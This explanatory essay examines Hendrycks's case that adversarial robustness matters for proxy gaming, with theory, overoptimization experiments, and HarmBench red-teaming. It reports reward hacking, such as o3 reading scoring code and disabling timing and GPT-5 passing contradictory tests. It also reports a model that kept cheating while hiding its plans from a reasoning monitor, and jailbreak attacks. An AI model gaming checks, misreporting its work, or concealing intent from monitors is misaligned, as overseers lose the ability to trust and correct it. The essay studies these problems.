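# Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety on Robustness and Proxy Gaming

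## The argument that connects robustness to proxy gaming

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which researches large-scale risks from AI and draws more people into the field. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and created MMLU, a leading exam for language models. He has also publicly called for a pause in the training of frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

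Since 2021 Hendrycks has argued that an AI's learned proxy for human values must withstand a system optimizing against it. If he is right, adversarial robustness, a field that developed through work on image classifiers, is a core problem of AI safety.

### Proxies, reward models, policies and adversarial examples

A proxy is a measurable or learned stand-in for what people want, used as a target. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives examples from current AI training: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Proxy gaming, which Rogero and many others call reward hacking, means scoring well on a proxy without achieving what it stands for. For example, in Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial administration paid a bounty for dead rats and accepted a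 tail as evidence. As Hendrycks recounts in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, some people cut off the tails and let the rats go, and others bred rats for the bounty.

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgments to score another model's outputs. For example, people might read pairs of summaries and pick the better one. The network learns to predict their picks, and can then score millions of summaries without people having to read them. The policy is the model that acts or answers, here by writing summaries. Training pushes it toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

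Neural networks, including reward models, are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model err. A 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety shows the standard illustration, in which an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels a slightly altered version a gibbon. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give correct answers on adversarial examples.

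In the textbook, Hendrycks works through the arithmetic behind such failures for a very small classifier. It takes ten numbers, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the input belongs to class A. For one input, the sum is −3 and the probability is 5%. An adversary who can move each of the ten numbers up or down by 0.5 can choose every direction to suit the weight, which raises the sum by 5, from −3 to 2, and the probability to 88%. When the classifier takes only one number, a change of 0.5 moves the probability only from 88% to 82%. Each change is small, but the effects add up across the inputs, and a reward model that grades a long answer has a great many inputs.

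### The 2021 paper

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published a research agenda for the machine learning community. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google, and the other two authors were John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They divide the field into four areas:

- Robustness: building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events.
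- Monitoring: detecting malicious use, checking predictions and finding unexpected abilities inside models.
- Alignment: building models that represent human values and optimize them safely, although those values are hard to specify.
- External safety: using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks's 2023 summary of the paper renames this area "systemic safety".

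Adversarial robustness belongs to the first area, while proxy gaming appears under alignment, where the authors list four technical difficulties with proxies. Proxies are hard to specify, hard to optimize, and brittle, and they can have unintended consequences. Proxy gaming is the main case of brittleness.

Section 4.3 briefly connects robustness to proxy gaming. Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems that encode proxies "must become more robust to optimizers", which amounts to adversarial robustness. In their example, one neural network defines a learned utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is, and a second network maximizes that score. Wherever the first network rates an outcome too highly, the second can get a higher score by bringing that outcome about. It can therefore exploit errors in the utility function without being instructed to look for them, much as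 an attacker exploits errors in an image classifier. They conclude that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes.

Earlier in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues criticized most robustness research of the time as too narrow because it let attackers change an image only by an amount too small to notice. Someone writing malware doesn't need to make it resemble a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it. This matters for the argument because a policy can likewise produce any answer, so a reward model that resists only small perturbations has little protection.

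Hendrycks was more direct about the connection in comments he wrote later in 2021 for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He explained how each problem on the agenda bears on existential risk, a subject the paper had deliberately kept in the background. He included adversarial robustness because it is needed to counter proxy gaming. He also wrote that he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and that he expected to win them over with interesting problems and prestige rather than with philosophy. Adversarial robustness suited that plan well because a large academic community already worked on it. The link to proxy gaming may have been partly a way to recruit researchers, but whether the argument holds depends on its steps.

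### The argument in four steps

1. People will encode human values in a learned model, and that model will serve as a target.
2. Another system will optimize hard against the model.
3. Optimization of this kind finds the model's errors.
4. Learned models keep errors that an optimizer can find, and growing capability does not remove them.

Therefore developers must make their proxies robust, or else detect the gaming when it happens.

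Step 1 was a forecast in 2021 and now partly describes current practice. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lays out the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, which already has this form. Developers have no true reward function to consult, so they learn one from preference data and then train a policy to maximize it. But today's reward models mostly capture which answers people like, while Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, had in mind a broader model of human values that directs what other AI systems do.

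Step 2 depends on optimization pressure, or how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on a proxy. The textbook links this pressure to the incentives, the optimizer's ability and the time it has had. In a February 2023 talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks described a policy that optimizes a proxy as "functionally adversarial" to it. The policy is adversarial in its effect, but it has no hostile purpose.

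The analogy with adversarial examples is also loosest here, and Hendrycks acknowledges several differences in the textbook. An attacker usually wants the wrong answer for its own sake and usually finds it by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the model's output. A policy is optimized for a high score, and any harm to the real goal is a by-product. Step 3 is therefore not automatic, because a policy will do the intended task if that is the easier way to score well. Woodside and Hendrycks rely on this when they suggest that the optimizer can be "impelled to optimize the objective correctly" once gaming becomes difficult enough. On that reading, a proxy can have flaws as long as gaming it is harder than doing the task.

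There are reasons to expect cheating to take little effort, though. The 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety summarizes an interdisciplinary paper on why proxies fail in brains, firms and ecosystems. According to the paper, this failure has two conditions. Somebody must select or reward agents for their score on the proxy, and there must be enough ways to raise the score that have little to do with the goal. Actions that serve only the proxy tend to take less effort, so selection favors them. The company Lincoln Electric once paid typists by the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing a single key. The second condition resembles the lesson of the ten-number classifier, that an optimizer can reach a larger error when it has more options.

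Both sources use Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks thinks this version is misleading because it makes failure sound all-or-nothing. Some proxies hold up under far more optimization pressure than others, so robustness is worth working on. How much pressure a proxy can withstand is an empirical question, and the 2023 talk describes how to study it. An experimenter picks a strong reward model as the gold reward, the score that counts as the true goal, and trains a weaker proxy on its judgments. The experimenter then lets a policy optimize the proxy and tracks both scores. OpenAI researchers had by then measured how the two scores diverge.

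The argument depends most on step 4, because if errors disappeared as models improved, nobody would need a research program to remove them. Woodside and Hendrycks claimed in 2022 that general progress in AI "barely" helps adversarial robustness. Their evidence was that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is about the easiest test in machine learning. They gave adversarial robustness their top rating for importance and a middling one for tractability. Their claim about general progress also explains why the topic appealed to CAIS in particular. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page, the organization avoids work that improves safety only by making models more capable, and adversarial robustness looked like a clear case of a safety property that scaling would not produce.

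The policy also improves, which is a further reason for worry. The textbook argues that more intelligent systems will be better at exploiting proxies. It judges from the history of adversarial examples that attack has been easier than defense, but leaves open whether this will continue. The evidence on current models supports part of this. MIRI's 2026 survey finds that gaming has grown more sophisticated as models have grown more capable, with mixed results on whether it has become more frequent. The 2022 post lists some difficulties for the program: robustness methods greatly reduce ordinary accuracy, and little of what researchers had learned from images seemed to carry over to text. Hendrycks's view changed in 2024, the year of HarmBench, a test suite that measures attack success rate, the share of adversarial test cases that get a model to show a forbidden behavior.

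The 2021 paper classifies proxy gaming under alignment, but the 2023 talk introduces it as a robustness problem, and the textbook covers it in the robustness section, right before adversarial examples. By then, the connection between proxy gaming and robustness, which had once taken a paragraph to explain, was part of how Hendrycks organized the subject.

### Would a fully robust value function be safe to optimize?

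The boldest statement of the argument is in the 2022 post. If a learned model of human values could withstand every adversary, Woodside and Hendrycks write, it "should be safe to optimize". One can check this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes a goal for learning proxies that fits the idea closely: choose the proxy whose gap from the true value is smallest for the worst possible policy. Write V(π, T) for the value that policy π achieves on the true target T, and V(π, P) for its score on the proxy P. Suppose the gap between the two is never larger than ε, for any policy whatever. Let p be the policy that does best on the proxy and t the policy that does best on the true target. Then:

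V(p, T) ≥ V(p, P) − ε ≥ V(t, P) − ε ≥ V(t, T) − 2ε

The first and last inequalities use the limit on the gap, and the middle one holds because p has the best proxy score. So optimizing the proxy without limit loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible result. If ε is zero, it loses nothing, and the 2022 claim is correct.

However, this condition is strict, because the limit must hold for every policy the optimizer could reach, including bizarre ones that no human judge has considered. A reward model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary answers may fall far short of it, which is a good reason to care about robustness as well as accuracy.

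Developers never have the true target, T, only human judgments or some measurement, and they test a reward model for errors by comparing it with those. A bad outcome can therefore have two different causes. The model may approximate the right target badly, giving high scores to things that people would reject if they looked, and robustness addresses this fault. Or the target may leave something out, in which case a perfect copy leaves it out too. The inequality still holds then, but for the incomplete target instead of the true one.

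Most of the famous examples of proxy gaming involve proxies that omit something important. In one that both the 2021 paper and the textbook use, OpenAI researchers trained an AI on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it learned to circle one spot, hitting the same three targets for points while it crashed and caught fire. The game counted those points correctly. The Hanoi officials' proxy would likewise have failed even if they had counted every tail correctly. YouTube used watch time as a proxy for video quality, and a predictor of watch time with no exploitable errors would still have promoted inflammatory videos, because people did watch them. Better adversarial robustness would not have helped in any of these cases, so they are odd examples to use in arguing for it.

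In an experiment the textbook describes, human judges compared video clips of a simulated claw and chose the one that seemed closer to grasping a ball. The claw learned to fool them by hovering between the camera and the ball. A reward model that reproduced the judges' verdicts on every conceivable clip would keep rewarding the hover. Whether this counts as a failure of robustness depends on how the right answer is defined. If it is the judges' verdict, robustness is achievable but not enough to prevent the gaming. If it is what the judges would say with perfect information, a fully robust model is safe almost by definition, but the claim offers little help in building one.

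Hendrycks's textbook sorts the defects of proxies into structural errors (the metric excludes things people value), limits to supervision (judges lack time, information or computing power) and lack of adaptivity (the proxy stays fixed while circumstances change). Only some of the limits to supervision, chiefly reward models that are too small or undertrained, are approximation error in the strict sense. For the other defects, he predicts that future models "may become adept at representing our wider set of values", after which the reliability of proxies will depend mostly on resistance to adversarial attack. According to the 2022 post, general progress should similarly help models with moral judgment but do almost nothing for their robustness. If both expectations hold, omissions will shrink on their own and robustness will become the bottleneck. The case for prioritizing robustness rests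 more on this coherent but uncertain forecast than on the analogy with adversarial examples.

Others have tried to guard against a wrong target directly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that all correlate well enough with the true reward, so the policy gains little by exploiting the gaps in one of them. It also cites an established division of faulty proxies into those that weigh the right things wrongly, those that measure the wrong concept, and those that cover too narrow a domain. All three are faults in the target, so they would remain even if a model learned the target perfectly.

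Hendrycks's recent writing has turned to the choice of target. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Whether or not the charge is fair, it concerns people who would deliberately choose the wrong target, and a more robust model of their values would only help them pursue it.

### Detecting the gaming, and correcting the target

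If a proxy cannot be made safe, it may still be possible to detect when a policy is gaming it. In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks presented anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behavior unlike anything a system has encountered before, as the alternative to repairing the proxy. He argued that policies that game a proxy often behave strangely, so a detector could call in a human reviewer or switch the system to a cautious fallback. He distrusted any single solution and wanted several of these defenses at once. CAIS took the same position that year, when it put the robustness of proxy models first in a list of research areas that needed more funding and added that developers must also be able to notice when a system has started gaming.

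One clear advantage of detection over robustness is that it can respond to what the proxy leaves out. A burning boat going in circles looks wrong even if the score counter is accurate. But a recommender system that drifts toward angrier videos over several months might not look anomalous.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognize random noise as something new. They wanted detectors that miss little and raise few false alarms, because operators start to ignore a detector that raises too many. They also singled out human approval as a proxy that encourages deception, and suggested research on honest models and on checking statements that people cannot verify quickly. Woodside and Hendrycks note the objection that an alarm comes too late if the system is already practically unstoppable.

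A more basic problem is that the detector is usually a learned model too. If training penalizes a policy whenever the detector fires, the policy is also optimized against the detector, so steps 2 to 4 apply to the detector as well. The 2022 post acknowledges this when it says that monitoring systems need to be robust to adversaries. So although the argument's conclusion joins the two remedies with "or", the second depends on the first when the optimizer has an incentive to avoid detection.

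The 2021 paper has a separate proposal, value clarification, for targets that are themselves mistaken. The idea is that events can expose a proxy's faults, just as maximization can. People's values have shifted as they faced new questions, such as whether to infect volunteers for medical research, and a fixed proxy would have missed the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI systems that can do expert-level moral philosophy and find the flaws in a stated objective. They suggest starting with problems from the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students, and working up to simulations of what people would endorse after long deliberation.

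This part of the program addresses omissions most directly, and it was the least developed. In the 2022 post, Woodside and Hendrycks gave it the same top rating for importance as adversarial robustness and the lowest for tractability, and under current research they wrote only "Nothing." They also reported the objection that nobody would trust moral progress that came from a machine. The objection has some merit, because if other systems had to satisfy a machine philosopher before acting, its approval would be another proxy, and they would be under pressure to find the arguments it wrongly accepts.

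## What theory and experiments show about optimizing a proxy

In steps 2 and 3 of his argument, Hendrycks predicts that a system optimizing hard against a proxy will find the proxy's faults. Most of the evidence concerns proxies that leave out part of the intended goal. A smaller body of work, which OpenAI began in 2022, isolates the errors a learned model makes in copying its target. Adversarial robustness is a remedy only for these errors.

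### A theorem about incomplete proxies

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked under what conditions optimizing an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

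If the machine's optimization converges, it converges to a state where every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing.

This outcome is not necessarily worse for the person than the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value of a state is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. That is a large loss for a world that started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for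 one that started with 2 of each, worth 4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns when optimizing an incomplete proxy can make true value arbitrarily low. They prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, exactly when a certain set of states is compact for every level of value. The set contains all states that are within the resource limit and worth at least that level, ignoring the floors. Compact means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world bad.

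Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the happiness example satisfies it, yet the world that started with 2 of each ends up better off, since the floor stops the machine from sacrificing any more beauty. It is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

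He proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. This condition is also easier to apply. For example, a university department that maximizes its publication count meets it if its papers currently have some significance and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

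Both results describe the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives. They also concern things the proxy leaves out, and robustness does not fix those omissions. The theory therefore supports Hendrycks's worry about optimization pressure more than it supports his remedy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favor changing the proxy repeatedly as a remedy. They prove that a person can guarantee improvement by replacing it often enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world. They assume that the machine wastes no resources and that the person knows which attributes currently matter most. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure such things.

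### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Two of Hendrycks's co-authors from 2021, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, worked on the early experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies that each differed from a known true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

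More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In one case, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward was higher when commutes were shorter, while the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp did not move.

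Only the highway proxy correlated negatively with the true reward. The other proxies that led to gaming did so despite a positive and often strong correlation. A developer who checked only whether a proxy generally agreed with the goal would have approved most of these proxies.

However, four of the nine proxies did no such harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and did well on both measures, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level. This fits Hendrycks's view that step 3 is not automatic.

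Pan and colleagues also tested anomaly detection, the second of Hendrycks's two remedies. Their detectors compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. The detectors were simple first attempts, but their results suggest that comparing actions is not always enough to detect a policy that games its proxy.

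All nine proxies were hand-written formulas. The experiments therefore show the effects of optimizing a faulty target, but provide little evidence about errors in a learned one.

### How far a learned reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied learned reward models directly, using the design Hendrycks described in his 2023 talk. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

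They used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the policy to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

To measure how far optimization had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give it than the old one was. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the new policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows these curves:

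- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a determines how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
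| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 7.99 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling 8,000 answers takes 800 times as much compute as sampling 10 and produces the same gold reward. A developer who could see only the proxy score would not notice, because that score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

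As reward models got larger, b fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. For reinforcement learning, the value of a barely changed. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data gave a clear improvement, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

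Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as growing robustness, and even a small change in b has a large effect. In the invented example, halving it to 0.125 doubles the best achievable gold reward, from 1 to 2, and moves the peak from 147 answers to about 24 million. With the original b, the gold reward at 24 million answers would be back to zero. This is probably the best quantitative case for Hendrycks's program, because a more robust proxy can be optimized much further before the gold reward starts to fall. It also complicates step 4, since the improvement came from ordinary scaling. Robustness to deliberate attack may or may not improve in the same way.

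The decline is evidence about step 3. Suppose a proxy score were the gold score plus random noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed and equally variable. Answers scoring 2 points above average on the proxy would then average 1 point above on the gold score, and answers scoring 4 above would average 2 above. Optimizing the proxy would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but would not lower it on average. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in the gold score, so random noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. They mostly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

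Gao and colleagues unexpectedly found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. Pan and colleagues had found that capable agents did more damage. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and their policies all started from a model that already gave sensible answers. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that exploitation always grows with the size of the policy.

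Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. They also treated the gold model as correct by definition, so their setup leaves out any gap between what judges approve and what people want.

### Can fresh human feedback replace robustness?

The proxies in these experiments stayed fixed while the policy's answers moved away from those the proxies were trained on. Developers can instead keep collecting human judgments and retraining the reward model. In 2023, safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much this helps.

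Gleave's research nonprofit, FAR.AI, had made an argument close to Hendrycks's in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that most plans for aligning an AI rely on helper models to train or check it, and that those plans fail if the main model exploits the helpers. FAR.AI accepted that people can correct a reward model during training, but saw a significant risk that the main model would exploit it faster than people could respond.

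Greenblatt replied that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers the current policy gives, not about every possible answer. Each round of human feedback makes it safe to optimize a little further, and the next round corrects whatever the policy has exploited in the meantime. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human feedback, an expense that companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce. He also thought that a policy exploiting its reward model would usually just be less useful, and that developers would notice early.

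Gao and colleagues had worked out a simple version of this. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. With reinforcement learning, each stage adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold reward, so all k stages together give:

d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Under this formula, both the best distance and the gold reward at that distance grow in proportion to k. Ten times as many rounds of feedback would allow ten times as much gold reward, which is the result Greenblatt's argument depends on. But the formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the judge is always right. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short.

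Gleave accepted much of the objection. He agreed that the worst likely result of ordinary training with human feedback is a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not dangerous. His main reply was that the amount of feedback needed depends on how well the reward model generalizes. If it learns a general lesson from each correction, the amount may grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, it could grow exponentially. He pointed out that training image classifiers on adversarial examples has made them harder to fool but not secure, and he saw no reason why human feedback would work better by accident.

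He also expected feedback to become scarcer where it matters most. Current training may mainly bring out abilities a model already has, which takes few examples. Teaching a model to do something better than any human would take far more examples, and people might not be able to judge the results. He also worried that rewarding bad behavior even briefly could leave something in the model that later training teaches it to hide. Greenblatt doubted that such brief rewards would have much effect.

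Greenblatt's position therefore holds only if judges can recognize a bad answer, feedback arrives before the policy has moved far, and mistakes do little harm in the meantime. He explicitly granted the first condition, but called the danger of an AI fooling its human judges a different problem. Gleave needs only one of the conditions to fail. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger than Gleave's for today's chatbots, but it is less convincing for the systems Hendrycks has in mind, whose work people may be unable to check. Even for those systems, it doesn't follow that robustness research is the answer. FAR.AI itself preferred to look for training methods that work even when the helper systems are exploitable, since many researchers had already worked on robustness with modest results.

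Greenblatt also argued that newer methods such as direct preference optimization avoid the problem because they train the policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports Gleave. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and found that performance under these methods also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline.

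It is still an open question how much feedback a given amount of optimization requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the policy's distance from its starting point and the supply of preference data as two separate budgets. According to the paper, earlier work often took the proxy as given without examining how far the data behind it would allow a policy to move. The paper's eventual goal is accurate scaling laws that include both budgets.

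### Proxy gaming in recent models

Developers also train and test models with automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, and these proxies may stay the same through a very large number of attempts. Evaluators have found a lot of gaming in this setting. In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, compared with 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks probably because o3 could read the whole scoring function. In one of them, which asked for a faster program, o3 searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

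Such counts depend on someone recognizing the gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by changing the unit tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is a case of gaming. On one version, built from real software repositories, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

In August 2026, METR found that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how it was scored.

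These findings are strong evidence that capable models exploit a fixed proxy when they can. They are weaker evidence that adversarial robustness is the cure, because unit tests and timers are ordinary programs, and the problem is that they don't check enough. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a situation closer to the one that concerns Hendrycks. They had one language model read the written reasoning of another during training on coding tasks, and penalized the model being trained whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans to do so.

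## HarmBench and other adversarial tests of AI systems

Step 4 of Hendrycks's argument is that exploitable errors persist as models become more capable. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The results support the claim fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about proxies because the model under attack is usually a chatbot rather than a reward model.

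### How HarmBench works

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. By 2024 researchers had many automated methods for red-teaming language models, but they had evaluated them in at least nine different ways, so nobody could tell which worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common test. Much of the team worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks was the last author.

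HarmBench contains 510 behaviors that most people would not want a public model to show, such as writing malware or harassing someone. Its creators drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to write them. Of these behaviors, 400 involve only text and 110 also include an image. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviors and use the other 410 only for testing. Some behaviors are contextual, meaning they refer to a specific document or situation, so a search engine is little help. One author searched Google for 20 of these contextual behaviors and 20 from each of two older test sets. About half of the behaviors from the older sets were easy to find, but none of the contextual ones were.

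The main measure is the attack success rate. Let y be a behavior, x₁ to x_N the test cases that an attack produces for it, and f(x) the model's answer to test case x. A classifier c gives 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Then:

Attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

If 30 of 200 test cases succeed, the success rate is 15%. A test case succeeds if the model clearly attempts the behavior, even if the code it writes would not run. Otherwise, a model could look safe only because it was incompetent.

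With older scoring methods, changing how much text a model generated could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. Every attack had a low success rate against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter far more than size. The lack of correlation is good evidence for step 4, since larger models in a family are generally more capable. The differences between families also suggest that developers can improve robustness.

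### Training against an attack

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Mazeika and colleagues' version, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step, an automated attack called GCG improves a few of them against the current model. Training then makes the harmful answers less likely and a refusal more likely, and mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The process took 16 hours on eight processors.

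GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30% to 32% for two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Averaged over a larger set of attacks, however, the R2D2 model ranked third in robustness, behind those two models. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0 and a comparable model got 6.5.

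Robustness of this kind depends partly on anticipating the attack, and someone defending a chatbot can't know what the next attacker will try. A developer defending a reward model may find attacks easier to anticipate, because the optimizer that the reward model has to withstand is the developer's own policy.

### HarmBench's classifier is also a proxy

The classifier that decides whether an attack succeeded is a proxy for human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues expected people to game it, because researchers compete to build attacks and defenses that score well. Several earlier attacks had used the same classifier both to search for successful prompts and to report the results, so a prompt that merely fooled the classifier would have counted as a success.

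HarmBench has two safeguards against this. Before relying on a classifier, Mazeika and colleagues gave it a prequalification test with three kinds of unusual answers:

- answers that begin with a refusal and then show the behavior anyway
- harmless paragraphs on random subjects
- harmful answers that show a different behavior from the one requested

Their classifier judged 95.7% of these correctly on average. An older metric that mainly looks for refusals managed 32%.

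Mazeika and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for researchers to use while developing an attack, and prohibited researchers from optimizing against the one that determines the final score. The development classifier started from a different model and used half as much training data. On examples that people had labeled, the final classifier made 41 errors and the development classifier made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two distinct enough, but the development classifier shares more than half of the final classifier's errors, so an attack tuned on the development classifier could still benefit from flaws in the final one.

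This arrangement resembles the split between proxy and gold reward in the experiments on reward models. HarmBench's main results, however, concern whether a chatbot refuses to help a person who wants to misuse it. A value proxy has to remain accurate while a policy is trained to score well on it, and a chatbot that refuses every harmful request might still be a poor judge of whether an answer is honest or a plan is wise.

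HarmBench meets one of the demands in the 2021 paper, because its attackers can write whatever they like instead of making only tiny changes to an input.

### Misuse as a second reason for robustness

HarmBench's stated purpose is to limit malicious use. In December 2023, Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* had presented this as a separate reason for safety researchers to work on robustness. Earlier discussions had mostly concerned AI systems that oversee other AI systems. O'Gara's argument, which does not depend on proxies, was that future models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that jailbreaks could defeat a model's training to refuse.

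In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by the safety research organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt replied that companies could manage the danger without robust models. A company could remove most biology knowledge from its main model and offer a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity. Several AI monitors would flag suspicious queries, people would check the worst of them, and the company would ban offenders and report them to the police.

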